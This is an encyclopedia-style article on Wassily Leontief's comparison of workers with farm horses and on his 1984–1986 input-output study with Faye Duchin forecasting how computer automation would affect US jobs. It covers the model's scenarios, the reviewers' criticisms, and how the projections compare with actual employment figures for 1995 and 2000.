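# Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin's automation forecasts, 1982 to 1986

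## Leontief's comparison of workers with farm horses

Technological unemployment is joblessness that occurs because machines reduce the labor needed for production. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether it can last. Between 1979 and 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that it could, and that computers would cause it by replacing workers as tractors had replaced farm horses. In the same period, he and the economist Faye Duchin built a model of the US economy to estimate how computers would affect jobs by 2000. The model's results were milder than the predictions in his essays. In their 1986 book, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided certain conditions held.

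Leontief (1906–1999) studied in Leningrad, took his doctorate in Berlin in 1928 and moved to the United States in 1931. He taught for decades at Harvard and later directed the Institute for Economic Analysis at New York University. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for input-output analysis, a method that describes an economy by what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its product. Leontief (1985), in *Why Economics Needs Input-Output Analysis*, recalled that he had compiled his first table, of 44 sectors of the US economy in 1919 and 1929, to explain the effects of technological change. In "Machines and Man", an essay for a special issue of Scientific American (1952) on automatic control, he considered whether such systems would cause widespread technological unemployment.

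In September 1982, thirty years later to the month, Leontief returned to the subject in the same magazine with *The Distribution of Work and Income*. The timing helped him, because US unemployment stood above 10 percent from that month through June 1983, as the economics blog Conversable Economist notes. Skeptics saw the timing as a reason to doubt such forecasts. In *The New Economy*, a May 1983 Time cover story by Charles P. Alexander, the management consultant John Diebold remarked that people usually predict disaster from automation at the bottom of a recession and forget about it a couple of years later.

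### The argument

Leontief made the case most fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The volume came out of a National Academy of Engineering symposium. He gave the keynote speech there, according to the Cato Institute. The website Fabius Maximus reproduces the chapter's text.

Leontief began with the steam engine. Over two centuries, machines driven by new sources of energy took over heavy physical work. Workers did not become less important, because somebody had to control the machines, and this took more thought as the machines became more intricate. Employers competed for this labor, and real wages rose. Production needed fewer hours per person, and families took part of the gain as free time, which Leontief called "voluntary technological unemployment". By the beginning of the Second World War,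 the average American work week had fallen to 42 hours, from over 70 a century earlier.

Leontief argued that computers break the pattern because they take over the mental work into which people had moved. He thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who performs a task "by following specific instructions". Human labor would therefore lose its place as the most important factor of production, just as horses became less important on farms and then disappeared from them when tractors came. But he gave no estimate of how many workers follow specific instructions, or of how soon machines could do their jobs at a competitive cost.

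The usual reply was that a worker who loses a job in one industry will find one in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief answered that this is no more valid as a general rule than the claim that horses who lost their jobs in transport and farming could necessarily have gone on to other productive work. He had made the same point in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) by citing John Stuart Mill, who first held that displaced workers would always find equally good jobs and later conceded that machines could reduce the total demand for labor. The horse comparison is a good argument against "necessarily", since one counterexample is enough to show that nothing guarantees re-employment. It doesn't show that people, who learn new trades and also buy what the economy makes, will fare as horses did. Leontief offered separate arguments for that, based on wages and services.

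Leontief accepted that when labor becomes less useful, lower wages can delay the replacement of workers by machines, and sometimes had. A farmer could likewise have delayed buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats. But machines can keep improving without limit, while a ration of oats or a real wage can fall only so far, and he added that for human beings the limits are narrow. A wage cut therefore delays replacement only until machines improve enough to offset it.

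The growth of service jobs was the obvious evidence against Leontief's comparison in 1983. He attributed it to what he called lateral shifts. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of income on services than on food, clothing or appliances, and firms start to buy from specialists the services they once provided for themselves. Meanwhile, computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old smokestack industries. Employment figures show only the net result. Leontief expected the shift to services to slow once they supplied 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, after which displacement would outweigh it, but he gave no date. He also conceded that nobody could interpret the employment figures properly without a much more detailed factual analysis of displacement, which is roughly what he and Duchin set out to supply.

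According to Conversable Economist, Leontief's 1982 essay contains very little about technology creating new industries, goods and jobs. The 1983 chapter has the same gap. Leontief treated services as able to absorb only a limited number of workers, but there is no fixed limit if people keep inventing things to want.

Leontief also warned that productivity statistics can make labor look increasingly productive even as machines replace it. The standard measure of labor productivity divides output by the number of workers or, better, by hours worked. Suppose a telephone exchange employs 1,500 operators and handles a constant number of calls, *Q*, while automatic switchboards gradually replace manual ones. With *L* operators left, measured labor productivity is *Q*/*L*, which rises as *L* falls and goes to infinity when the last operator leaves. Meanwhile, the number of calls per automatic switchboard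 falls, reaching its lowest point when the machines handle every call.

Leontief had used the same puzzle in 1979 with real operators and with horses. He wrote that handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators around 1950 and a few dozen by 1979. On farms, as tractors replaced horses, the harvest per horse rose and the harvest per tractor fell, even though the horse was steadily becoming a worse value than the tractor. An employer choosing between technologies ignores both ratios and compares the total cost of all inputs under each. High labor productivity is therefore no evidence that employers need labor. Leontief added that if employers needed less labor, the competition that had raised both wages and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) would begin to push them down.

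### Dating the comparison

Later writers disagree about when Leontief first compared workers with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, give 1983. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, gives 1966 but cites no text from that year. Leontief certainly discussed the horse and tractor in the 1979 article, which he based on his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. There he used them mainly to illustrate the productivity puzzle, and when he turned to policy he insisted that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote.

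The September 1982 essay is a weaker source for the comparison than its date suggests. Leontief argued in it that human labor would not remain the principal factor of production. But the only horses in the long passages that Conversable Economist quotes are a team on an Iowa farm half a century earlier, which Leontief uses to illustrate a point about family income.

Leontief made the full comparison in 1983. On April 30, the newsletter *Bottom Line Personal* carried a short piece in which he set out most of it in plain words. He wrote that horses became unnecessary and that a farmer could not delay the switch to a tractor by feeding them less. The farmer got rid of them, and no political problem followed because "horses don't vote". Leontief's academy chapter, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), adds the claim about re-employment and the reasoning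 about limits. Its best-known sentence circulates in more than one wording, with the same meaning. The database For Work / Against Work quotes it from page 3 with "man's role" in production, while the text on Fabius Maximus has "the role of humans". In September 1983 he published the economic argument again, this time for demographers, in *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*.

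### Oats, horses and tractors

The history of working horses has two stages, like Leontief's history of human labor. For most of the nineteenth century, mechanization widened the range of tasks that required horses, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of a history of working horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of US horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Engines later replaced them on farms, where their number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained, and farmers owned more than 4.5 million tractors. Two years later, the US Department of Agriculture stopped reporting the number of horses and mules, according to Rasmussen's *The Impact of Technological Change on American Agriculture, 1862–1962*.

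Olmstead and Rhode think cheap horses and cheap feed slowed the adoption of the tractor. Their explanation is simpler than Leontief's because it doesn't require farmers to cut rations. Farmers who bought tractors needed fewer horses, but the number of grown horses could not fall quickly, so their price dropped. In 1925 a mature horse cost less than half of what it had in 1915, in real terms. Tractors also raised farm output, partly by freeing land that had grown feed (a horse ate the crop of about three acres a year), and this lowered crop prices, including the price of feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The delay was longest in the South. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in the East South Central states had a tractor, yet horse prices there had already halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities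 were getting rid of horses. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to southern buyers.

The reprieve was temporary, as Leontief said, and horse breeders soon recognized this. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one. A permanent 10 percent fall in the ratio of price to cost cut the share of colts in the herd by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s horses usually made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, though most farms still worked with them. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing half the colts needed to sustain the herd. The herd's average age rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

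The number of horses fell largely because breeders stopped replacing them. This weakens the comparison, since human parents do not plan births by the price of labor. Leontief recognized that the labor supply mattered. He wrote in 1979 that technological unemployment would not exist if the population suddenly began to shrink, and in 1983 that involuntary unemployment depended on the labor supply failing to adjust.

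Tractors also had to improve before they could replace horses. Early models could plow but could not work among growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tires made tractors fit for hauling in the 1930s. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Most farms did not stop needing them until the early 1940s.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2013), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about horse prices. They built a model of US farming from 1910 to 1960 in which a farmer rents whatever mix of tractors, horses, land and labor is most profitable. Using actual prices and wages, they reproduced the spread of the tractor closely, and then changed one thing at a time:

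- With horse prices fixed at their 1910 level, adoption hardly changed, because the price of the animal is a small part of the cost of working with horses.
- With farm wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model fell about 30 percent short of the actual number of tractors in the late 1950s.
- With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, the model fell short severely, and most of all after 1940.

The wage result reflects how much human labor a horse requires. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950, and the second great wave of tractor buying came during that rise. Consistent with this explanation, Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year, and another 760 million hours of caring for animals.

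The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri's model treats feed separately, as a running cost, so their experiment with horse prices is weak evidence about oats. They also take the price of a horse as given, whereas Olmstead and Rhode's main claim is that the tractor drove it down. The wage result matters more for Leontief's purposes, because he brought in oats only to illustrate wages. It shows that cheap farm labor slowed the tractor's adoption but did not stop it. His word "temporary" fits the history less well, since four decades, about as long as a working life, passed between the peak of the horse population and its near-disappearance.

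### Hours, income and imagination

Leontief wrote that the market, if left alone, would deal with surplus workers as efficiently as it had dealt with surplus horses. He added that the outcome would have been different if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party. Congress could then have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

Leontief's serious proposal had two parts. The first was to share out the remaining work through shorter hours, fewer workdays, longer vacations, earlier retirement, and more schooling before people entered the labor force. He did not want employers to raise wages to make up for the lost pay, because more expensive labor would only lead them to buy machines sooner. He therefore also proposed an "income policy", his term for transfers that supplement wages when the market pays labor less. He pointed out that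 the United States already had several such programs, including Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare. For richer countries, he had in mind policies like Sweden's. For poorer countries, where governments can seldom manage direct transfers well, he recommended public works and the employment of surplus workers.

In 1979 Leontief dismissed the idea of favoring labor-intensive methods as "Luddite medicine" that would do more harm than the disease. He also did not expect investment to create many jobs. Adding one job had required perhaps $10,000 of capital twenty years earlier and required $20,000 by 1979, and he expected the figure to reach $50,000 or more in another twenty years. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift. Leontief held that policy should spread jobs and income fairly without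 obstructing technology, even indirectly.

In his 1982 essay, Leontief uses an Iowa farm family to illustrate how this might feel. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with its horses, and nearly all of its income was in effect wages. Fifty years later it worked far less and its implied wages were perhaps no higher, but it lived much better on the return from its machinery. No income had to be redistributed, because the same family earned both the wages and the return. Where other people own the machines, an income policy has to redistribute the income. Otherwise, he wrote, "everyone would starve in Paradise" if technology supplied all goods without work.

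Conversable Economist objects that the example leaves out neighboring farm families. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the 1930s and 2 to 3 percent by 1982, so for roughly nine in ten farm families the smooth transition meant leaving farming. The objection is fair. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had eliminated the work of about 1.7 million people and at least 956,000 farms. The history also weakens the case for Leontief's pessimism, because most people who left farming found other work and the horses did not.

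Leontief guessed that many workers would take the benefits of automation as leisure, with a work week of perhaps 30 hours, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *One economist who wants tighter federal grip on US economy*. He did not regard idleness as a danger in itself. He answered those who doubted that ordinary people could fill the time by pointing to the Victorian upper classes, some of whom hunted or went into politics while others produced great literature and science.

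Near the end of the 1983 chapter, Leontief named creative imagination as the only human faculty that it seemed machines could not replace. He called it indispensable to art, science and leadership, including business leadership. He did not present it as a source of mass employment, and thought that only a relatively few outstanding people ever win general recognition for their imagination. He expected everyone else to use theirs in private life, and wanted schools to prepare them by cultivating taste and pursuits that earn no money.

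## The input-output study with Faye Duchin

In April 1984 Leontief and Duchin gave the National Science Foundation a report, *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*, which supplied the detailed analysis of displacement that Leontief's essays had lacked. Oxford University Press published the book version, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, in 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, examined the 1984 report's assumptions and numbers in detail in *Automation of America's Offices* (1985). Hunt and Hunt, two researchers at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, did the same in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), concentrating on office jobs.

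### The Austrian model

In 1982 Leontief complained that the press was full of speculation about automation and robots, while only Austria's government and scientific agencies had assessed the consequences systematically. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987) recall in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* that he thought the Austrian study offered the best model available for projecting conditions in the United States.

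*Microelectronics and Unemployment in Austria*, by three of the Austrian researchers (Dell'Mour, Fleissner and Sint 1982), explains the team's method, which centered on an input-output table. The team multiplied each industry's output by its labor coefficient (the labor it uses per unit of output) to get hours of work, then divided by the annual hours of one employee to get the number of jobs. A second model estimated final demand, meaning goods and services bought for consumption, investment, government use or export. The team added it because an input-output table cannot show whether a country can pay for what it wants to buy.

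In this model, microelectronics could change the labor coefficients, the materials and equipment that industries buy from one another, and final demand. The team used the example of a word processor, which might double a typist's productivity but barely change what an office spends on paper. If Austria made typewriters but no word processors, its imports would also rise.

To change a labor coefficient, the team needed three numbers: the share of an industry's workers whom a technology could affect (*s*), the extent to which it had spread among them (*v*), and the output per hour with the new equipment as a multiple of the old (*p*). The coefficient falls by the fraction *s* × *v* × (1 − 1/*p*). For example, if a tenth of an industry's workers type, and word processors have reached half of them and doubled their hourly output, the industry needs 2.5 percent less labor per unit of output. The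 team took *s* from census data. For *p*, it used questionnaires sent to 200 firms and international figures, many of them from trade union institutes, and admitted that the numbers were very rough.

According to Ayres and colleagues, Leontief and Duchin kept the input-output core but departed from the Austrians in three ways. They took final demand, apart from investment, from an outside forecast. They made the model dynamic, so that one year's growth affects investment. They also divided workers into 53 occupations, whereas the Austrians had divided them by sex and four levels of education.

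### From purchases to jobs

In an input-output table, each row lists an industry's sales to every other industry, and each column lists its purchases. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives its technical coefficients, the amount of each product it uses to make one unit of its own. Leontief recalled that engineers often claimed not to know what their plants used, so he would read out his own estimate. The engineer would object that it was completely wrong, and Leontief would ask for the right figure. By his account, the US government needed about seven years to produce a table. The latest table he and Duchin used covered 1977.

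Let *x* be the list of all industries' outputs, *y* the list of final demands and *A* the table of technical coefficients. Output must cover what industries use up and what final buyers take, so

*x* = *Ax* + *y*, which gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each output by its labor coefficient and adding up the results gives total labor.

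An invented economy with two industries illustrates the method. Final buyers want 100 units of office services and no computers. Before automation, each unit of office services takes 0.1 units of computers and 1.0 of labor, and each unit of computers takes 0.2 units of office services and 0.5 of labor. The 100 units of office services require 10 of computers, whose makers need 2 more of office services, which require another 0.2 of computers, and so on. The inverse matrix adds up this endless but rapidly shrinking series. Offices then automate, and each unit of office services now takes 0.2 units of computers and only 0.7 of labor.

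| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output of offices | 102.0 | 104.2 |
| Output of computers | 10.2 | 20.8 |
| Labor in offices | 102.0 | 72.9 |
| Labor in the computer industry | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Total labor | 107.1 | 83.3 |

Labor per unit of office services falls by 30 percent, but total labor falls by only 22 percent. The lower labor coefficient alone would save 30.6 units of labor, but making the extra computers, and the office services that their makers use, requires 6.8 units. A study of the offices alone would miss this effect, which is the main reason for using an input-output table. The example keeps final demand fixed at 100. If automation made office services cheaper and people bought more of them, the loss of labor would be smaller, but the equations do not include this response.

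Firms buy computers as equipment that lasts for years, and they buy more when they are expanding, but the example treats computers as something offices use up, like paper. Leontief and Duchin therefore worked with four linked matrices and made investment depend on the growth of each industry's output. An industry that grows quickly orders machines, and the makers of those machines hire workers and place orders of their own. When growth slows, these orders fall and the machine makers employ fewer people.

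### Scenarios S1 to S4

Leontief and Duchin ran the model under four versions of the future:

- **S1:** no further automation, and no other technological change, after 1980.
- **S2:** computer-based technologies spread slowly after 1980.
- **S3:** they improve and spread faster.
- **S4:** the same technology as S3, with final demand scaled to the labor force that would be available.

The technologies were computers, robots, computer-controlled machine tools, electronic office equipment and electronic teaching devices. For demand, Leontief and Duchin used the moderate-growth forecast from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the government agency that publishes the official job projections. They added investment in computers where they thought it appropriate.

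All the results depend on Leontief and Duchin's assumption that only computer-based technologies raise productivity after 1980. This isolates the effect of computers, as they intended, but the BLS had forecast demand for an economy in which productivity grew for many reasons. If demand grows as the BLS forecast while farms, bakeries and trucking firms become no more productive, they have to hire great numbers of people. S1 therefore needs far more workers than the country would have, and it is useful only as a baseline for the other scenarios.

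### How word processing changed a coefficient

Leontief and Duchin set most of the new coefficients by judgment, after reading case studies and the trade press. They stated their assumptions, so readers can trace an assumption's consequences, as Hunt and Hunt did for typing.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor cuts typing time by 80 percent, so a typist produces five times as much per hour. They also assumed that it affects all of a typist's work and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Typist labor per unit of output then falls by 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The calculation has the same form as the Austrian one.

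Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. Typing therefore took up 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2, or about 39 percent, of secretarial work. Multiplying this by 56 percent gives a fall of about 22 percent in secretarial labor per unit of output.

The 80 percent saving matters most here, and it came from the optimistic end of the evidence. A 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management* had reported output gains of 500 to 1,000 percent. Two other studies Leontief and Duchin cited supported savings of up to 50 percent, one of them at a Wall Street law firm, and another found a saving of 20 percent at a research organization. With a 20 percent saving, the same calculation would cut typist labor by 14 percent. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that any extra demand for typing, such as more drafts, would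 be temporary in a well-managed office.

According to OTA, Leontief and Duchin also expected office technologies other than word processing to affect 35 percent of secretaries and 45 percent of their time by 2000, and to save three-quarters of that time, which removes about another 12 percent of the work. In S3, the labor coefficient for stenographers, typists and secretaries together falls to 65 percent of its 1977 level in 1990 and 45 percent in 2000. OTA lists the study's assumption for word processing as 80 percent of a secretary's time affected, far more than Hunt and Hunt's figures imply.

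### The labor that computers would save

The study's main result is that with fast automation (S3), the economy would need over 11 million fewer workers (8.5 percent) in 1990 than under S1 to produce the same goods and services, and over 20 million fewer (11.7 percent) in 2000. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), which describes the study as the most extensive of its kind, rounds the range to 8 to 12 percent.

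The effect differed greatly between occupations. OTA calculated the figures below from the report's tables. Its totals differ slightly from those in the text, perhaps because of rounding.

| | S3 against S1, 1990 | S3 against S1, 2000 | Share of jobs, 1978 | Share of jobs in S3, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | +5.5% | +21.5% | 15.6% | 19.8% |
| Managers | −13.9% | −41% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
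| Clerical workers | −32.4% | −45% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| All workers | −8.4% | −11.4% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the additional professionals were engineers and computer specialists. The shares of craft workers, machine operatives, laborers, service workers and farmers also rose, mainly because computers had little effect on their work in the model.

The 20 million are additional workers the economy would have needed without computers, not people out of work. Total employment still grows by 76 percent between 1978 and 2000 in S3, compared with 98 percent in S1. Even clerical jobs grow by about 13 percent, because their share of employment shrinks more slowly than total employment grows. In S3, the economy needs more workers in 2000 than the projected labor force could supply, and the shortage would be larger without computers.

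### Projections within the labor supply

Leontief and Duchin therefore lowered demand until the available workers could meet it, which gave S4. They had to cut it by 4.4 percent in 1990 and 17.8 percent in 2000. Labor requirements fell by more than demand did, because slower growth reduces investment, and workers who make capital goods, especially craft workers, then lose jobs.

Hunt and Hunt obtained the S4 figures from Duchin and calculated the changes between 1982 and 1995.

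| | Jobs in 1982 (thousands) | Jobs in 1995 (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34.0% |
| Professionals | 16,292 | 25,858 | +58.7% |
| Managers | 11,218 | 12,484 | +11.3% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3,270 | 4,761 | +45.6% |
| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1.4% |
| Secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7.2% |
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72.4% |
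| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18.2% |
| Telephone operators | 355 | 356 | +0.3% |
| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39.4% |

Leontief and Duchin's boldest forecast was that clerical employment would stop growing while total employment rose by a third. Clerical work had grown from a tenth of US employment in 1940 to a fifth in 1980. They expected the number of secretaries to fall only slightly, because demand for secretarial work would grow almost as fast as word processors reduced the labor it required.

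The projected rise in farm employment follows from the assumption about productivity. In the model, people eat more, computers do little for most farm work, and nothing else can raise productivity, so farms must hire more workers. Hunt and Hunt point out that nobody expected farm employment to rise after decades in which tractors and other improvements had greatly reduced it.

The total is also puzzling for a scenario scaled to the labor supply. It grows 34 percent, well above the 25 percent in the BLS's moderate projection for the same years. OTA describes that scaling only for 1990 and 2000, so the scaling may not have limited the 1995 figure.

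### What Leontief and Duchin concluded

Leontief and Duchin built S4 by assuming that everyone in the projected labor force has a job. It shows how far consumption could rise in that case, but it cannot forecast how much unemployment automation will cause. It can also show whether workers would have the right skills for the available jobs. In the 1984 report, Leontief and Duchin warned of a mismatch if schools and training changed so slowly that people in 1990 still had the skills and expectations that suited the jobs of 1978. Then 744,000 managers and over 5 million clerical workers could be unemployed while about as many jobs in other occupations stood vacant.

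In the report, Leontief and Duchin wrote that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on technological unemployment by 2000. To reach one, they would have to include other kinds of technological change, which would alter what people bought as well as how firms made it. In the book they were more definite, concluding that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. They drew on studies of manufacturing, offices, education and health care, and on a count of the workers needed to make the new equipment. They made this conclusion conditional on how well the economy managed the change, including a possible surplus of 5 million clerical workers.

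This conclusion is compatible with Leontief's essays, which set no date for labor's decline. The study's projections end in 2000 and take the growth of demand as given, so they cannot show whether an economy will always find new uses for displaced workers. They do suggest that the decline would be slow at first. The labor saving in S3 averages about 0.6 percent a year over two decades. By Leontief's figures, the American work week had shortened by about 0.5 percent a year in the century before the Second World War. At that pace, shorter hours could have absorbed nearly all of the saving, but the work week had stopped shrinking by 1982, according to Scientific American's summary of his essay.

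## How the forecasts compare with the reviews and the employment record

Reviewers in the 1980s drew opposite lessons from Leontief and Duchin's study, depending on whether they looked at total jobs or office jobs. OTA looked mainly at the total. In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), a chapter of its report on factory automation, it called the study "a major advance" toward a model of how automation in one industry affects jobs in others. It agreed that computers were unlikely to cause large increases in national unemployment before 2000, because firms would hire people to build the new equipment and the labor force would grow more slowly than before. OTA was more worried about local unemployment, because some regions depended heavily on a few declining industries.

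Reviewers who examined the clerical projections thought they were too pessimistic. Hunt and Hunt gave the most detailed criticism, and two panels of the National Academies reached similar conclusions.

### Word processors and the work they create

Leontief and Duchin expected typists with word processors to produce five times as much, based on a trade magazine's figure. The savings that the other cited studies supported would have doubled output at most, and Leontief and Duchin did not explain why they preferred the much higher figure. Hunt and Hunt criticize this choice. They mistakenly call the fivefold output a 500 percent gain, when it is a 400 percent gain, but the error does not weaken their criticism.

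Hunt and Hunt also rejected the assumption that word processors create no lasting new work. Offices buy them partly because they have more work to do, such as extra drafts, form letters and updated statistical reports. People ask for more of these documents as they become cheaper to produce, and managers cannot easily tell when they have asked for too many because nobody measures an office's output well. Producing many goods and services had also come to require more paperwork and data. Between 1972 and 1982, changes in the mix of occupations within industries slightly raised clerical employment in the economy as a whole. In finance, which adopted office computers early, these changes reduced clerical employment, but the industry's growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as they removed.

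Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would spread at the same rate and have the same effect in all industries and in firms of all sizes. Hunt and Hunt replied that banks and insurers already had many of them and could not gain again from introducing them. Law offices that reuse long passages of text would save more time than offices where every document is different. A firm with a single secretary would keep her even if she typed much faster. Leontief and Duchin had allowed for the size of banks when they projected the spread of cash machines, but apparently made no such adjustment for secretaries. Hunt and Hunt thought that forecasters also tended to forget the cost of installing, maintaining and learning to use the equipment, and the hours when it did not work.

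### Demand that does not respond to prices

Nearly every reviewer objected that Leontief and Duchin held the growth of demand fixed while costs fell. In the two-industry example in the previous section, automation cut the labor needed for 100 units of office services from 107.1 to 83.3. If wages were the only cost and prices followed costs, the price of office services would fall by 22 percent. Customers who kept spending the same amount would then buy 29 percent more, and total labor would return to 107.1. Employment would fall if purchases grew by less than 29 percent and rise if they grew by more.

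The National Academies panel reviewed evidence on how strong the response is. Levy and colleagues studied five American industries between 1960 and 1980. Productivity growth lowered prices and raised sales enough to increase employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminum. It did not do so in steel and automobiles, though steel had seen little technological change. Denny and Fuss found that direct dialing at Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972 reduced the labor needed per unit of output, most of all in the least skilled occupations, but output grew so much that employment in the four occupations they studied still rose. Osterman found that employers cut clerks and managers after buying computers and added some back within a few years, but generally not enough to make up the loss. The response is often large, but there is no general rule that it will be large enough to prevent job losses.

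The objection is weaker against total employment in S4, because Leontief and Duchin assumed that everyone in the labor force had a job. It still applies to the mix of occupations, because they kept the composition of demand from S3. Banking and insurance, which employ many clerks, therefore could not expand faster as computers made their services cheaper. Ayres and colleagues found the same fault in the Austrian model. They also warned that computers' effect on a whole industry might be smaller than the margin of error in an input-output model's estimates.

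### An unrealistic baseline

Hunt and Hunt thought the occupational projections were much less useful because they assumed that only computers raise productivity. Even extending each industry's past trends in a straight line would have given a better baseline than S1, which could never happen. The National Academies panel called this a more serious defect than the thin evidence on how much labor computers save. Both reviews used the projected boom in farm jobs as their example.

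The assumption may also exaggerate the effect of computers. A firm that spends more on computers may spend less on other machines that would have raised productivity. Computers might then only keep productivity growing at its usual rate, and no more workers than usual would be displaced.

Hunt and Hunt nevertheless praised Leontief and Duchin for publishing their assumptions, and urged the BLS, which did not explain its own judgments about technology, to do the same. They thought the model could become a valuable tool with a better baseline, but warned that its elegance might lead readers to credit it with results that came from the assumptions.

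Hunt and Hunt themselves forecast that clerical jobs would grow at an average or slightly below-average rate, and that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase", though perhaps more slowly than total employment. The National Research Council's panel on technology and women's employment was more cautious in its report, *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986). It expected clerical growth to slow, but even in what it considered the worst plausible case, the economy would add 2 million clerical jobs by 1995, an increase of 10.5 percent, while total employment grew by 22.2 percent. The panel found too little evidence for Leontief and Duchin's negative outlook, and the National Academies panel agreed in 1987.

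Leontief and Duchin anticipated part of this criticism in their 1984 report. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* notes that they wanted further work on materials, trade and the ways firms connect their machines. Duchin later turned to prices in a 1995 paper with Glenn-Marie Lange on the choice of technology in the US economy and the associated price changes. The paper cites Leontief and Duchin's book.

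### Jobs in 1995 and 2000

The official record comes from the monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the BLS. Comparing it with Leontief and Duchin's figures is complicated. They put employment in 1982 at 107.3 million, while the survey figure was 99.5 million. Theirs was already a projection, and it probably missed the recession. The survey also adopted a new classification of occupations in 1983, which moved cashiers from clerical work to sales. Hunt and Hunt warned that the change made earlier and later figures for occupations very hard to compare.

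The table therefore starts the actual record in 1983 and compares percentages instead of numbers of jobs. It leaves cashiers out of clerical work in both the projection and the survey, so the two start from almost the same number. Leontief and Duchin projected 16.5 million clerical workers for 1982, and there were 16.4 million in the survey for 1983.

| | Projected in S4, 1982–1995 | Actual, 1983–1995 | Actual, 1983–2000 |
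|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +34% | +24% | +34% |
| Professionals and technicians | +59% | +39% | +61% |
| Managers | +11% | +60% | +84% |
| Clerical workers, without cashiers | −5% | +12% | +14% |
| Secretaries | −7% | −14% | −33% |
| Farm workers | +46% | −2% | −8% |

Total employment reached 124.9 million in 1995, about 19 million below Leontief and Duchin's projection. It had grown by about 25 percent since 1982, as the BLS had projected in its moderate forecast. Leontief and Duchin projected too many jobs partly because their model gave farms and other industries no way to raise productivity without computers, not because they overestimated automation. This is clearest in farming, where they projected a 46 percent rise in employment and the survey showed a slight fall. The survey's category also includes forestry and fishing, but that cannot explain the difference.

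Leontief and Duchin's book was right about unemployment. The unemployment rate was 9.7 percent in 1982, 5.6 percent in 1995 and 4.0 percent in 2000. These figures support the book's conclusion more than they support the model, since S4 assumed full employment. The surplus of 5 million clerical workers that Leontief and Duchin had feared did not appear, because offices kept hiring.

Leontief and Duchin's largest error about office work was expecting computers to take over much of what managers do. The number of managers grew more than twice as fast as total employment. More generous job titles may explain some of this growth, but probably not most of it. Professional employment grew faster than average, as they had projected.

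### Secretaries and other clerical workers

Hunt and Hunt were right about clerical work as a whole but wrong about secretaries. The survey counted about 3.9 million secretaries in 1983, 3.4 million in 1995 and 2.6 million in 2000. The BLS had made the same mistake, since according to Hunt and Hunt it expected the number of secretaries to grow slightly faster than total employment.

Leontief and Duchin's forecast for secretaries was much more accurate than their critics had expected. Assuming total employment grew as fast as they projected, it implied a 31 percent fall in secretaries' share of all jobs by 1995. The share actually fell 30 percent from 1983 to 1995. The match is partly luck, because their category also included typists and stenographers, whose numbers fell even faster. It also does not prove that word processors saved 80 percent of typing time, because personal computers let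 managers and professionals type their own letters. That reduces the need for secretaries even if each secretary types no faster.

Leontief and Duchin overestimated how quickly the rest of clerical work would change. They projected that the clerical share of jobs, excluding cashiers, would fall by 29 percent between 1982 and 1995. Measured from 1983, it fell by only about 9 percent. Clerical employment grew half as fast as total employment, which is hard to reconcile with Hunt and Hunt's forecast of "average to slightly below average" growth. In the survey, clerical work's share of employment fell by about 1.6 percentage points, close to the 2-point fall in the National Research Council panel's worst plausible case.

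The record for smaller occupations is mixed. The number of bank tellers fell by about 10 percent between 1983 and 2000, whereas Leontief and Duchin had projected a fall of 18 percent by 1995. They expected the number of telephone operators to stay the same, but it fell by roughly a third. The number of cashiers grew, as they had expected.

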